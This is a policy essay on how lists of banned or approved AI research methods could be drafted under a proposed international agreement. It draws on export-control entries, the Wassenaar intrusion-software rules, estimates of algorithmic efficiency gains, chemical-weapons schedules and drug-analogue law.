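The US government has written both very broad and very narrow AI entries. In 2018, Congress required the Commerce Department to control exports of emerging technologies essential to national security. To work out which technologies these were, the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) that November. The office named 14 general categories and asked the public to help find specific technologies within them.

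The AI category had 11 examples, including neural networks and deep learning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), computer vision, speech processing, natural language processing, expert systems, genetic algorithms, planning, and AI chipsets. Crowell & Moring's *Identifying and Defining Emerging Technologies Subject to Control for Export* (2018), a law firm's commentary on the notice, called the categories broad and said they largely matched those in a Defense Department report on China from the same year.

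These would have been very hard to use as legal entries. They mix different kinds of categories, since deep learning is a field, genetic algorithms are a family of methods, and computer vision is defined by its application. They also overlap, so a neural network that translates speech would fall under at least three of them. "Planning" expressly included game playing, so it would cover a chess program. All five optimizer projects, including the convergence proof, would fall under "neural networks and deep learning".

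However, the bureau described the categories as representative areas in which to look for specific technologies, and did not propose to control everything on the list. It asked for criteria that would separate the important technologies from the rest, and said it did not want to extend its authority to fundamental research, which in export law roughly means research that scientists ordinarily publish and share. A list of fields works reasonably well for this kind of search because nobody breaks the law by working in a listed field.

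In January 2020, the bureau put a very different sort of AI entry into force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to export certain software to any country except Canada. The software had to be specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network common in image recognition, to analyse satellite pictures and similar data. It also had to do all of the following:

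- provide a graphical interface in which the user marks objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples of what the network should and should not find
- adjust the scale, colour and rotation of the positive examples to make them more alike
- train the network on the examples
- use the trained network to find objects by matching their rotational patterns with those of the positive examples

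Software must meet all four conditions to fall under the entry, so each condition narrows it further. The entry doesn't cover a program that the user runs by typing commands, because it has no graphical interface. It also doesn't cover a program that skips the colour adjustment or uses a transformer instead of a convolutional network. In *US imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020), the law firm Hogan Lovells also interprets the rule as covering only software that meets the technical requirements.

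This degree of detail fits the procedure the bureau used, which dates from 2012 and puts temporary controls on items that may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. It even lets officials identify an item by its model number. The entry was due to expire after a year, but *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021) extended it for another. An entry of this kind can keep a particular product from leaving the country, but it would do very little against algorithmic progress, because a competitor who knows the four conditions can design around any of them.

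### Intrusion software

Another export-control entry shows that describing what a technology does, instead of naming a field, can also cover too much. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries (41 in 2015) that agree on common lists of weapons and civilian technologies whose export they will control. In 2013 they added tools for "intrusion software", which broadly means software that evades a computer's defences to take data or make the machine run someone else's instructions. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) explains that the target was the kind of spyware governments buy to break into people's phones and computers.

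Defenders do the same things as attackers. A company that wants to know whether its network is safe hires people to break into it, and a researcher who finds a flaw often has to write a working attack to prove the flaw is real. The entry restricted the tools for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, along with the technology required to develop it, though it did not directly restrict the software itself. Those categories included much of the defenders' equipment and knowledge.

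American officials recognised this when they tried to put the entry into national law. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), they wrote that the controls would cover products for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a network) and proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Companies would have needed a licence to export these to any country except Canada, and officials would normally have refused one for items with "zero-day" capabilities, meaning attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker. The bureau also asked companies how many licences they would need for "deemed exports", which include sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague inside the United States. A security team with members from several countries might therefore have needed permission to discuss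 its own findings.

The bureau evidently suspected a problem, since it asked whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research. Privacy International, which had reason to favour the controls because it campaigns against government spyware, found that the text lacked strong and clear protection for such research. Industry also objected. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items*, the proposal would have substantially increased the number of controlled items and narrowed the exceptions.

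The bureau never put the 2015 proposal into force in that form. The Wassenaar countries took four years to fix the overbroad entry, which both its supporters and its opponents had criticised. In December 2017 they narrowed its wording on software that operates or communicates with intrusion software to cover only software that commands and controls it. They also exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents.

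Part of that repair depends on purpose, because no technical description could separate the defender's attack code from the attacker's. AI research has much the same difficulty. The weather service and the laboratory may use the same few lines of mathematics as an optimizer, and describing those lines more exactly won't show who intends to use them on a frontier model. A rule can at least exempt security researchers who report a flaw to the software's maker, because the report leaves a record. An optimizer's inventor has no comparable way to show that the work is harmless.

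### Where the efficiency gains came from

An entry's effect depends on how much progress comes from the methods it covers. A short list might be enough if a few large improvements account for nearly all progress, but only a very broad list will slow progress that comes about equally from thousands of small ones.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which of these is true of language models between 2012 and 2023. An earlier study had estimated that developers in 2023 needed about 1/22,000 as much compute as in 2012 to reach the same performance. The team wanted to know which inventions could account for an improvement that large.

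They first undid a small transformer's modern features one at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most changes raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Changing the learning-rate schedule (the plan for adjusting the step size during training) made a negligible difference. The optimizer and the normalization method, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, mattered more, but each still made less than a twofold difference.

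The gains also overlapped, so the improvements, including the switch to the transformer, together produced only a 7.9-fold gain over older models, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their individual effects. This somewhat weakens the worry that a developer could combine many improvements that are each too small to be covered by a word like "dramatically", because together they would probably save less than multiplication predicts.

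The team found the missing gains when it compared models of different sizes. Before the transformer, most language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one token at a time and keep a running memory. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team estimated a 352-fold advantage even for a transformer without the later refinements.

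The gain from a second change also grew with scale. Developers must divide their compute between making a model larger and training it on more text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that the usual recipe, known as Kaplan scaling after a 2020 OpenAI paper, used too little text for large models. Their correction, called Chinchilla scaling, gave a gain of about 3.7-fold at 2023 compute budgets. Everything else the team included added another 2.6-fold.

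Together these gains come to roughly 3,360-fold. Because they multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms, so the transformer's share is log 352 ÷ log 3,360, or 72%. Chinchilla scaling adds another 16%, for a combined 88%. Even a twofold gain from better optimizers would account for less than 9% by this measure.

If this is right, "optimizers" is a poor choice of entry, because it would restrict a large and active area of research to prevent a small part of the progress. But an optimizer can do more than improve efficiency at a fixed size. The team found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with SGD when each step used more than 128 examples. Large transformers might therefore have been impractical without a better optimizer, in which case some of the 72% would depend on it.

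The result is also of limited use to drafters, because they have to write the list before the inventions exist. Nobody in 2016 could have named the transformer. An entry that covered it would have had to say something like "new architectures for processing text", which would also have covered the many variations on the LSTM, most of which turned out to have little benefit. The concentration of progress in a few inventions therefore supports a small number of broad entries in areas where large gains seem possible. It gives little support to entries for named techniques, which can only list inventions that people already have.

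Chinchilla scaling would have been even harder to anticipate. In practice it is little more than a better ratio of text to parameters, so an entry naming an architecture or optimizer would not have covered it. An entry defined by a measurable property might have missed it too. The Chinchilla and Kaplan recipes perform about equally well at the model sizes the Kaplan researchers tested, and differ noticeably only in larger models. Officials who tested the new recipe on small models would have seen almost no saving in compute and allowed it.

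*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold figure, estimates a smaller gain from the transformer. It fits a statistical model to results from 103 transformers and 127 other systems, and finds that the transformer was worth about a sevenfold saving in compute, or only 20% of all gains. The two estimates differ mostly because Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, while the older paper sums it up in a single number. The older paper says its figure may be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute effectively.

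The newer study's direct experiments show the gap widening, but its largest transformer had about 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The team reports that the two large changes would still account for most of the gain if the difference in how the architectures scale were 25% larger or smaller than measured. The study did not test improvements in training data, and it stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Its total also differs from the older estimate by a factor of 6.5, which better data or many small inventions could explain. Drafters would need a much longer list if the 20% figure is right than if the 72% figure is, and the evidence doesn't yet show which is right.

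If the largest gains do depend on scale, a compute cap would prevent some of the progress that a topic list is meant to prevent. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at around 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold improvement. That is less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in performance every two years, would give over a decade. But MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is about 77 times the 2023 budget in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, so a developer who stayed under it could still have had the full gains from both the transformer and Chinchilla scaling.

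## How a list goes out of date

Drafters can only name methods they know about, so a topic list starts going out of date as soon as they finish it. When researchers come up with a method that no entry covers, someone has to notice it and realize it matters, and then whoever controls the list has to agree on an amendment. The new work stays legal until the amendment takes effect.

It can take a year or more just to notice that a method belongs on the list. When Google researchers introduced the transformer in June 2017, their main results were in translation from English into German and French. An official who read the paper that summer would have seen a better translation system that took less computing power to train. By the end of 2018, OpenAI's first GPT model and Google's BERT had shown that a transformer trained on general text could learn many language tasks with a little extra training,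 which would have been a much stronger reason to restrict the method. But by then anyone could download working code for it, so although an amendment could have restricted further research on transformers, people would still have known how to build one.

### Dead entries, swelling entries and gaps

An entry goes dead when the work it covers stops mattering. An entry for "LSTM architectures" would be nearly dead today, since almost all language models are transformers. Dead entries don't let anything dangerous through, but people still have to comply with them. In December 2025, the Wassenaar countries, whose shared export lists include the intrusion-software entry, removed their entries for underwater vision and light systems. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) explains that the equipment no longer had any military significance. The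 European Union deleted the same entries from its own list on November 20, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). European exporters therefore had to comply with the entries for almost a year after 42 governments had agreed to remove them.

An entry widens when its words come to cover more than they did when the drafters chose them. In 2018, an entry on "transformers" would mostly have restricted people working on language. Within a few years, researchers were also using transformers to label photographs, predict protein structures and forecast the weather, so the same entry would have covered hospitals and weather services. Readers may also disagree about how far an entry has widened. *Revising export control lists* (2018) points out that companies, regulators, foreign governments and academics always interpret such lists differently.

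Entries with numerical limits also come to cover more over time, because ordinary products improve until they exceed the limit. The EU used to require an export licence for rechargeable battery cells with an energy density above 350 watt-hours per kilogram. Its 2026 update raised that limit to 500 and doubled the general power limit for one class of industrial laser. In AI, an entry on "models with more than a billion parameters" would have affected a handful of laboratories in 2019 and many student projects by 2023.

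A list has a gap when no entry covers important new work. Gaps are probably harder to fix than entries that have become obsolete or too broad, because companies complain about entries that cost them money needlessly, while people whose work falls in a gap have no reason to report it.

### Testing old lists on later advances

A backtest applies a rule to the past to see how well it would have worked. The three lists below are reconstructions, based on the field's vocabulary at the time, of what drafters might have written in January of each year. Each list would restrict research on new methods in the areas it names.

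| Year | Entries |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Convolutional networks; recurrent networks, including attention mechanisms; optimization of deep networks; deep generative models; deep reinforcement learning |
| 2020 | Transformers and other sequence models; pre-training and transfer learning; automated architecture search; distributed training; deep reinforcement learning |
| 2023 | Architectures for large language models; scaling laws and pre-training data; instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback; prompting; efficient training and inference |

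Four later advances make a reasonable test: the transformer, compute-optimal training, the reasoning model and the agent scaffold. Compute-optimal training is the Chinchilla recipe for dividing compute between model size and training text. Reasoning models appeared in 2024. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which teaches them to work through a problem at length before answering. Agent scaffolds, which spread quickly from 2023, are programs around a finished model that let it use tools, keep notes and carry out a task in steps.

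| Would the list have covered it? | 2016 list | 2020 list | 2023 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Depends on the wording | Already known | Already known |
| Compute-optimal training (2022) | No | Arguably | Already known |
| Reasoning models (2024) | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Agent scaffolds (from 2023) | No | No | Partly |

In 2016, an attention mechanism (a way for a network to weigh which parts of a text matter most) was usually added to a recurrent network, such as an LSTM, which reads a text in order. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) introduced the transformer, which kept attention and removed recurrence. A 2016 list with a separate entry for "attention mechanisms" would have covered the transformer, but one that listed "recurrent networks, including attention mechanisms" arguably would not.

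The 2016 list doesn't cover compute-optimal training, because "optimization" there meant finding good parameter values. Under the 2020 list, officials could have called it a pre-training method, and a developer could have replied that it was only a way to budget compute.

The 2016 list covers reasoning models better than the 2023 list does. Its drafters would have been thinking of programs that play games, but their broad wording also describes the method used for reasoning models, which is training on automatically checked answers. By 2023, the kind of reinforcement learning that language-model researchers discussed most rewarded answers people prefer, and an entry named for that kind doesn't clearly cover training on checked answers. Frequent revision may therefore do little good if each revision follows the current jargon more closely.

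Scaffolds involve no training, so the older lists don't cover them. The 2023 entry on prompting covers the instructions a scaffold gives the model, but probably not the rest of the program.

All of this suffers from hindsight bias. The four advances are on the test because they succeeded, and it is hard to write a 2016 entry without being influenced by what happened in 2017. For example, the 2016 list includes reinforcement learning, but *Deep Learning*, the standard textbook that Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville published that year, has chapters on the list's other four areas and none on reinforcement learning. A list drafted from its contents page would have missed reasoning models. The test also ignores the harmless work that each list would have stopped.

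The Commerce Department's two AI entries are a partial check, since the officials who wrote them could not have known which advances would follow. "Neural networks and deep learning", from the 2018 notice, would have covered compute-optimal training and reasoning models, along with nearly everything else in the field. The 2020 entry on satellite-image software would have covered none of the later advances.

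### How much progress leaks out

A simple formula gives the cost of a delay. Suppose methods become g times more efficient each year, a share s of that growth comes from methods outside the list, and closing a gap takes L years. During the delay, unlisted methods stretch developers' compute by a factor of

leak = g^(sL)

Here s is a share of the logarithm of the growth. If g is 3, s is 0.3 and L is 2, the leak is 3^0.6, or about 1.9. A developer under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could then do what would have taken 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. If g is 6 instead, the leak is about 2.9.

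The higher value of g comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper that the research organisation Epoch AI released in December 2025. The paper estimates a capability score for each model from its results on benchmarks (standard tests), and fits a formula that relates the scores to training compute. In the paper's fit, multiplying compute by e (about 2.72) raises a model's score by 0.168, while better methods raise it by 0.297 a year at the same compute. Since 0.297 ÷ 0.168 is 1.77, a year of better methods raises the score as much as multiplying compute by e^1.77, or about 6.

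This estimate is very uncertain. Across three families of models, the team's results ranged from no improvement to a 50-fold saving each year. For the models that made the best use of their compute when they came out, the central estimate was about 9-fold a year, with a range from 3 to 40. Two months later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relied on a 2024 study that put the rate at roughly 2 to 6. The older totals, spread over the years from 2012 to 2023, give rates near the bottom of that range. A 22,000-fold gain is about 2.5-fold a year, and the 3,360-fold gain from Gundlach and colleagues is about 2.1. But those two studies measured how well models predict text, whereas benchmark scores also reflect improvements in post-training.

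| g | Where it comes from | Leak after 2 years (s = 0.3) | Leak after 4 years (s = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 3 | Assumption | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| 9 | Same, for the models that used compute best | 3.7 | 14 |
| 50 | Same, highest estimate | 10 | 109 |

The share s is at least as uncertain as g, because so much progress may come from a few inventions. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, a 2016 list that missed both the transformer and compute-optimal training would have left 88% of the growth outside, a leak of about 1,300-fold by 2023. A list that missed only compute-optimal training would have leaked 3.7-fold. In the backtest, which of these happened depended on how the drafters phrased the entry on attention. If the older estimate of the transformer's value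 is right, a list that missed it would have leaked only about sevenfold.

The formula also covers only one delay. Closing a gap doesn't erase what people learned while it was open, and if another gap opens straight away, the leaks multiply. Five delays of two years each, with g at 3, produce a 27-fold leak. The allowlist in MIRI's agreement would help by keeping unapproved methods out of large runs. But a ban would push researchers towards whatever it leaves out, which would raise s.

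### The Pentagon's list of critical technologies

The US Defense Department spent three decades trying to keep a technology list current. A 1979 law required it to identify technologies that would significantly advance another country's military if exported. The resulting Militarily Critical Technologies List was first published in 1980. *Protecting Defense Technologies*, a 2013 audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, describes more than 500 datasheets in 20 sections. Working groups of experts from government, industry and universities set the technical values at which each technology became critical.

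By 1982, Commerce Department officials were finding that the list was not specific enough for deciding on export licences. In 2006, GAO found that it was also out of date. The Defense Department responded by doubling the programme's budget to $4 million, and in 2008 it ordered updates to each section every two years instead of every four. It updated 15 of the 20 sections in 2009. But in 2011 it stopped the updates and disbanded the working groups for lack of money, and the 2012 budget was only about $1.5 million. By the 2013 audit, no section met the two-year rule. The sections on information systems and information security, which are fast-changing fields, had each received one full update in six years, and parts of a companion list of emerging technologies dated from 1999.

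To decide on exports, the department's export-control office had long relied instead on about 50 engineers of its own and an informal network of outside experts, whose knowledge was more current than any publication. That works for officials who judge applications one at a time, but an official from the list's own programme warned that it left no record for later decisions and didn't ensure consistent ones. This would be a serious defect in a research ban, because scientists can't look up the engineers' opinions.

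Officials also told GAO that a version specific enough to be useful might have to be at least partly classified. An AI list could have the same problem. If an entry named the exact training method that worried the drafters, every laboratory would learn from it which method was worth trying.

The DoD Inspector General (2016) called the list ineffective, five years after its last update, but the department still had a legal duty to maintain it and an internal policy that told staff to use it. The department had asked for relief from that duty in 2015, but the Commerce Department opposed the request. Congress then ordered another list, which the 2019 defence act requires the department to update every year, according to a law firm's summary, Wiley Rein's *GAO Highlights Key Tech Security Efforts—and Gaps—at DOD*. GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies* later found that officials had begun compiling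 the new list without deciding how to communicate it to other agencies.

These failures are only moderate evidence of how a research ban would fare. The Militarily Critical Technologies List was advisory, and the Commerce Department had a separate, binding control list, so little harm was done when the advice went out of date. Governments would probably spend more on a list meant to prevent a catastrophe. Still, the advisory list's working groups had around 500 experts and couldn't keep to a two-year cycle.

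### Lists that need unanimous agreement

Wassenaar's members revise their lists every year. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that a group of experts prepares the changes and all members then decide on them by consensus, usually in December. Brockmann and Héau point out in *The multilateral export control regimes* that these decisions are not legally binding, so each government has to put them into national law.

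Even with a meeting every year, adding a new technology can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. National adoption adds further delay. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports that the European Commission adopted the EU's version of the 2025 decisions on September 14, 2026. The Council and Parliament then had two months to examine it. An L of four years is therefore realistic for an international list at its slowest, which gives a leak of 8.6 when g is 6.

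Any member can also block a change. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that Russia has been vetoing new entries. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Are new US export controls rules on chips and other critical tech* reports no significant additions in the 2023 and 2024 annual cycles. Proposals on quantum computers and metal 3D printers failed. Members could still clarify entries and delete obsolete ones, but large gaps remained.

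A consensus rule doesn't always prevent additions. In 2023 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which also includes Russia, added controls on three new processes for making heavy water, a material used in some reactors. Such small technical gaps may be easier to close because no member has much to lose. The Australia Group, which controls exports useful for chemical and biological weapons and doesn't include Russia, recently extended its controls on DNA-building machines from those that make chains longer than 1,500 bases to those that make chains longer than 500.

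Governments have responded to the vetoes by acting without Russia. France and Britain introduced national controls on quantum computers and semiconductors in 2024, and since 2025 the EU has added entries that its members accept outside the consensus procedure. This works for exports if the countries that make the goods take part. It would work less well for AI research under MIRI's agreement. If China vetoed an entry, the United States could still ban the research at home, but Chinese laboratories could continue it.

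China's export list shows two ways to reduce the delay. In October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed 23 AI entries, which Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) summarises. Exporters had to register transfers of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement, before the revised list took effect. One entry also covers the weights (the trained parameters), source code and architecture of models that rank in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export. Officials won't need to amend that test as models improve, but a company signing a contract can't be sure whether its model will still be in the top ten on delivery.

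The proposal would do little to slow algorithmic progress, because it exempts AI technology that is already public, including methods in academic papers. A ranking is also much easier to apply to finished models than to research, because nobody can rank an optimizer that hasn't been built yet.

### AI systems as researchers

All these delays come from a period when people did most of the research. The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act say today's models can already automate some of it. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for automating AI research and development range from 2028 to 2033. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* tracks the length of programming tasks that AI agents complete 80% of the time. This metric is relevant because testing a new training method involves a lot of programming, but it doesn't measure whether agents can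 think of methods worth testing.

If AI systems doubled the pace of research, so that two years of progress took one, g would become g². With s at 0.3 and L at 2, a rate of 6 a year would then leak 8.6-fold instead of 2.9-fold, and governments would have to halve the delay to get back to 2.9. At four times the pace, they would have to cut the delay to six months. Under a procedure like Wassenaar's, which relies on an annual meeting, a method that appeared at a random point in the year would not be considered for six months on average, leaving no time to change national laws.

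AI could also speed up part of the amendment process. Officials could notice gaps sooner by having models read new papers and training code and flag anything that resembles restricted work. AI would do much less to help governments agree. The thirty-day emergency restrictions in MIRI's agreement would suit a faster pace better than an annual vote, as long as neither country habitually let them lapse.

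A compute cap would also slow automated AI researchers, since they too would need large runs to find some of the biggest gains. The British bill's one compulsory entry targets automated AI research directly.

MIRI's agreement would let people keep using existing AI systems, and scientists could ask those systems for training methods that the prohibited list doesn't cover. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, and they concede that further advances could make their agreement less effective. If governments didn't sign it until 2030, the models people could legally use would probably be much better than 2025 models at finding gaps in the list, so the list would need a much faster amendment procedure from its first day.

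## Ban lists, permitted lists and catch-all clauses

Lists take time to amend, and the type of list determines whether a new method is allowed in the meantime. Under a ban list, a laboratory can use a training method nobody foresaw until someone changes the list, unless officials can show that the method falls under an existing entry. Under an allowlist, the laboratory has to show that its method is already on the list or wait for an authority to add it.

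Delaying an update to the list can keep a new method legal or keep it out of use, depending on the type of list. If MIRI's agreement had only a ban list, the United States or China could veto a ban on a dangerous new method. The agreement also has an allowlist for larger training runs, so either country can keep a new method out of those runs, even a harmless one that the other wants to use for medical models.

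A broad entry such as "optimizers" prohibits too much research on a ban list and permits too much on an allowlist. The type of list also affects how a company would describe a new optimizer to officials. It would claim that the optimizer was nothing like Adam if Adam were banned, but just a version of Adam if Adam were approved.

Drafters can also add a catch-all clause to a ban list to cover unlisted work based on its purpose, effect or similarity to a listed item. Officials can then act on a new method immediately. They still have to prove that the ban applies, and this is harder than under a plain list because proving what a method is for or what it does takes more evidence than proving that it is a listed item, such as an optimizer.

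### MIRI's allowlist for training runs

The AI Technique Whitelist in the agreement by Scher and colleagues applies to training runs above 10^22 FLOP. It mostly matters for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, because the agreement forbids nearly all larger ones. Before a run covered by the list, the developer gives the Coalition Technical Body access to all the training code and data, and the body approves a set of small changes that the developer may make during it. The American and Chinese inspectors who check the code against the list can each withhold approval.

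Within that range, the list limits training to the methods the technical body has approved. It also helps inspectors detect forbidden research. The drafters point out that a novel method in someone's training code would be evidence that restricted research had taken place. Inspectors would need to interpret that evidence with some care, since the method might have come from permitted work on a medical application or from a country outside the agreement.

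Developers don't have to report a run below 10^22 FLOP or check it against the list. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone may keep outside a monitored building, can finish a run of that size in about a week, so a small group could test new methods about 50 times a year. Article VIII would still restrict some of this work, but no inspector would read the code. If methods became three times as efficient each year at this scale, then after 4.2 years a run just under the threshold would match one that took 10^24 FLOP at the start, because 3^4.2 is about 100. If they became six times as efficient each year, it would take 2.6 years. Both times are probably too short, because Article VIII would slow the research and some large gains only appear in large runs.

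Article IV also doesn't say whether successive runs on the same model count as one run. If they count separately, a developer could train a model in stages of just under 10^22 FLOP each and never have to consult the list.

It is harder to decide what counts as one technique, which the agreement doesn't define. Suppose the technical body lists the optimizer Adam by name. Most developers now use AdamW, which handles one term of the formula differently. Inspectors would have to decide whether AdamW still counts as Adam, and then whether the next variation does. A developer could get from Adam to a quite different optimizer through a series of changes that each looked too small to refuse.

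The technical body could instead approve exact code. A computer can check in seconds whether two files are identical, but developers would need permission to fix a bug or move the program to another company's chips. The body could also approve a formula and a permitted range for each setting, which would leave room for ordinary tuning and might be the most practical choice.

Even a precise list of approved techniques doesn't settle which combinations are allowed. If developers can use or leave out each of 40 techniques, they have 2^40, or about a trillion, possible recipes, and nobody will have tested more than a tiny fraction of them. Chinchilla scaling would probably have passed inspection, since it used methods that everyone already had. To stop it, the technical body would have had to approve only particular ratios of text to parameters, which few people would think of as techniques.

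An allowlist works well for methods that fit no existing category. A note to *Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It gives the example of AlphaGo, the state-of-the-art Go program in 2016, whose development doesn't divide neatly into pre-training, post-training and inference. Officials with an allowlist wouldn't need to classify such a method, because developers couldn't use it in a large training run until someone had approved it. But the list covers only training, so it doesn't restrict a new agent scaffold or a better way to pick answers from a finished model.

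The agreement gives no criteria for adding a technique and no deadline for deciding. It also leaves the allowlist out of the thirty-day emergency powers, so removing an approved technique that turned out to be dangerous would seem to require the ordinary procedure. In the meantime, inspectors could refuse to approve new runs, and the technical body could pause existing ones that showed worrying capabilities.

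### Chemical weapons and the test of purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has both a list and a catch-all. Its three schedules name toxic chemicals, and ingredients for making them, that governments must declare and inspectors may check. The ban itself covers every toxic chemical and every ingredient for one, listed or not, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Diplomats call this the general purpose criterion. Chlorine appears on none of the schedules, and waterworks may use as much of it as they need, but using it as a weapon violates the convention.

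In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed by Soviet chemists. No Novichok was on the schedules, and this gap had weakened declarations and inspections for more than twenty years. Using one as a weapon was still illegal under the general purpose criterion. In November 2019 the member states agreed to add the family to the schedules, the first change they had ever made to them, and it took effect in June 2020.

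An AI treaty could copy this arrangement by prohibiting all research intended to make general-purpose AI more capable, and using a topic list only to decide where to inspect. An outdated list would then do less damage. But purpose would be harder to prove than it is for chemicals. A hospital has no use for forty tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient, so that quantity would show it was meant for something else. The closest equivalent in AI is the size and type of a group's experiments. A weather service that tested its optimizer on large language models, for example, would need to explain why. However, a method described in a two-page paper gives inspectors no quantity to measure. Its inventor may honestly intend it for forecasting rain, and language-model laboratories could still read the paper and use the method.

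The convention also forbids a purpose that is easier to ban. People who fill shells with nerve agent mean to hurt someone, whereas people who build frontier AI mostly mean to make money or cure diseases. A purpose test for AI would have to forbid trying to build more capable general models, which many people consider a good aim, and the test would then start to resemble a ban on a very broad topic.

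MIRI's agreement does not require proof of purpose for training runs. Under Article II, officials assume that unauthorized AI development that breaks the training limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. Article VIII has no such presumption for research.

### How drug makers get around lists

Drug law is probably the fullest test of what happens when people redesign things to escape a list. By August 2026, 155 countries and territories had reported 1,525 new psychoactive substances to the UN's drugs and crime office, 110 of them for the first time in 2025/6, according to UNODC (2026). UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) counts 755 on the global market in 2024. Europe's drugs agency was monitoring 1,050 such substances and recorded 50 new ones in 2025, according to EUDA (2026). UNODC (2026) reports that such a drug lasts less than two years on average in a national market, so a legislature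 that takes two years to name one will often ban it after dealers have stopped selling it.

Some of these substances would have appeared without any bans, and better laboratories also find more of them. Naming a drug seems to work against that drug. UNODC's *Emerging analogues of brorphine* (2025) reports that four countries detected brorphine, a potent synthetic opioid, in 2021, and only one did in 2023, the year after it came under international control. But several close relatives, known as orphines, have appeared since 2024. CFSRE, an American forensic research centre, thinks the controls on brorphine sped up this diversification. But it also says the relatives appeared about four years after the controls, which is a long time if manufacturers just wanted a replacement.

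To get ahead of such changes, some governments ban whole classes of chemicals by their structure. When China announced a class ban on synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate the effects of cannabis, officials knew of 297 variants worldwide, 103 of them in China (Zhang, 2021, *Nation to become first to control entire class of synthetic cannabis*). The ban covered seven core structures and took effect on July 1, 2021. Chemists were soon found to be making cannabinoids with a different core, called OXIZIDs. According to UNODC's *New generation of synthetic cannabinoid receptor agonists circumventing legal controls* (2022), OXIZIDs made up four of the seven synthetic cannabinoids first reported in East and South-East Asia in 2021, and manufacturers likely developed them to get around the ban.

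That inference is reasonable, but the count was preliminary and came from only four countries. Hair samples from nightclub visitors in New York also suggest that people had taken one OXIZID before the ban took effect, though manufacturers had known since at least May that the ban was coming.

The Colombo Plan, an intergovernmental organisation in Asia, says that China's 2019 class ban on fentanyls led manufacturers to make nitazenes, another family of opioids, and that China's July 2025 ban on nitazenes led them to make orphines, a third family. The second shift doesn't quite fit the dates, because UNODC had already listed five new orphines in May 2025. The ban may still have increased the trade in orphines, since UNODC recorded more detections of them afterwards.

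Wider classes would close some of these gaps but would also restrict useful chemicals. The ACMD, which advises the British government on drugs, notes that the drug company Janssen developed antipsychotic medicines, such as droperidol, that are structurally related to the orphines. A definition broad enough to cover every future orphine might also cover those medicines.

Chemists often find their substitutes in old research. The OXIZIDs, for example, are based on a compound that academic scientists designed in the 2000s to treat pain. AI researchers could likewise search decades of abandoned methods, and a ban on a whole family of current methods would give them a reason to.

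### Similarity and effect in drug law

In 1986 the US Congress passed the Analogue Act, a catch-all for drugs that the U.S. Supreme Court's *McFadden v. United States* (2015) describes as "substantially similar" to those on the federal schedules. Prosecutors have to show that a substance resembles a listed drug in its chemical structure, that it has a similar effect or the seller claimed or intended one, and that it was meant for people to consume. The Act doesn't say how similar two molecules have to be, so trials often depend on conflicting testimony from chemists.

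Stephen McFadden sold bath salts, a street name for a group of synthetic stimulants, and his case was about how much a seller has to know. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS clarifies the knowledge requirement applicable to prosecutions* (2015) explains that prosecutors can prove either that the defendant knew the law controlled the substance or that he knew the specific features that made it an analogue. All nine justices voted to send the case back to the lower court, according to SCOTUSblog's *McFadden v. United States*.

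The knowledge requirement would be less of an obstacle in AI, because researchers usually understand their methods much better than dealers understand chemistry. But similarity would be harder to establish. Chemists can compare drawings of two molecules, whereas two optimizers can look different on paper and behave almost identically, or differ by one term and behave very differently. A law that required similarity to Adam in both design and effect might not cover Muon, much as China's ban did not cover the OXIZIDs. A law that required only a similar effect would cover almost every good optimizer.

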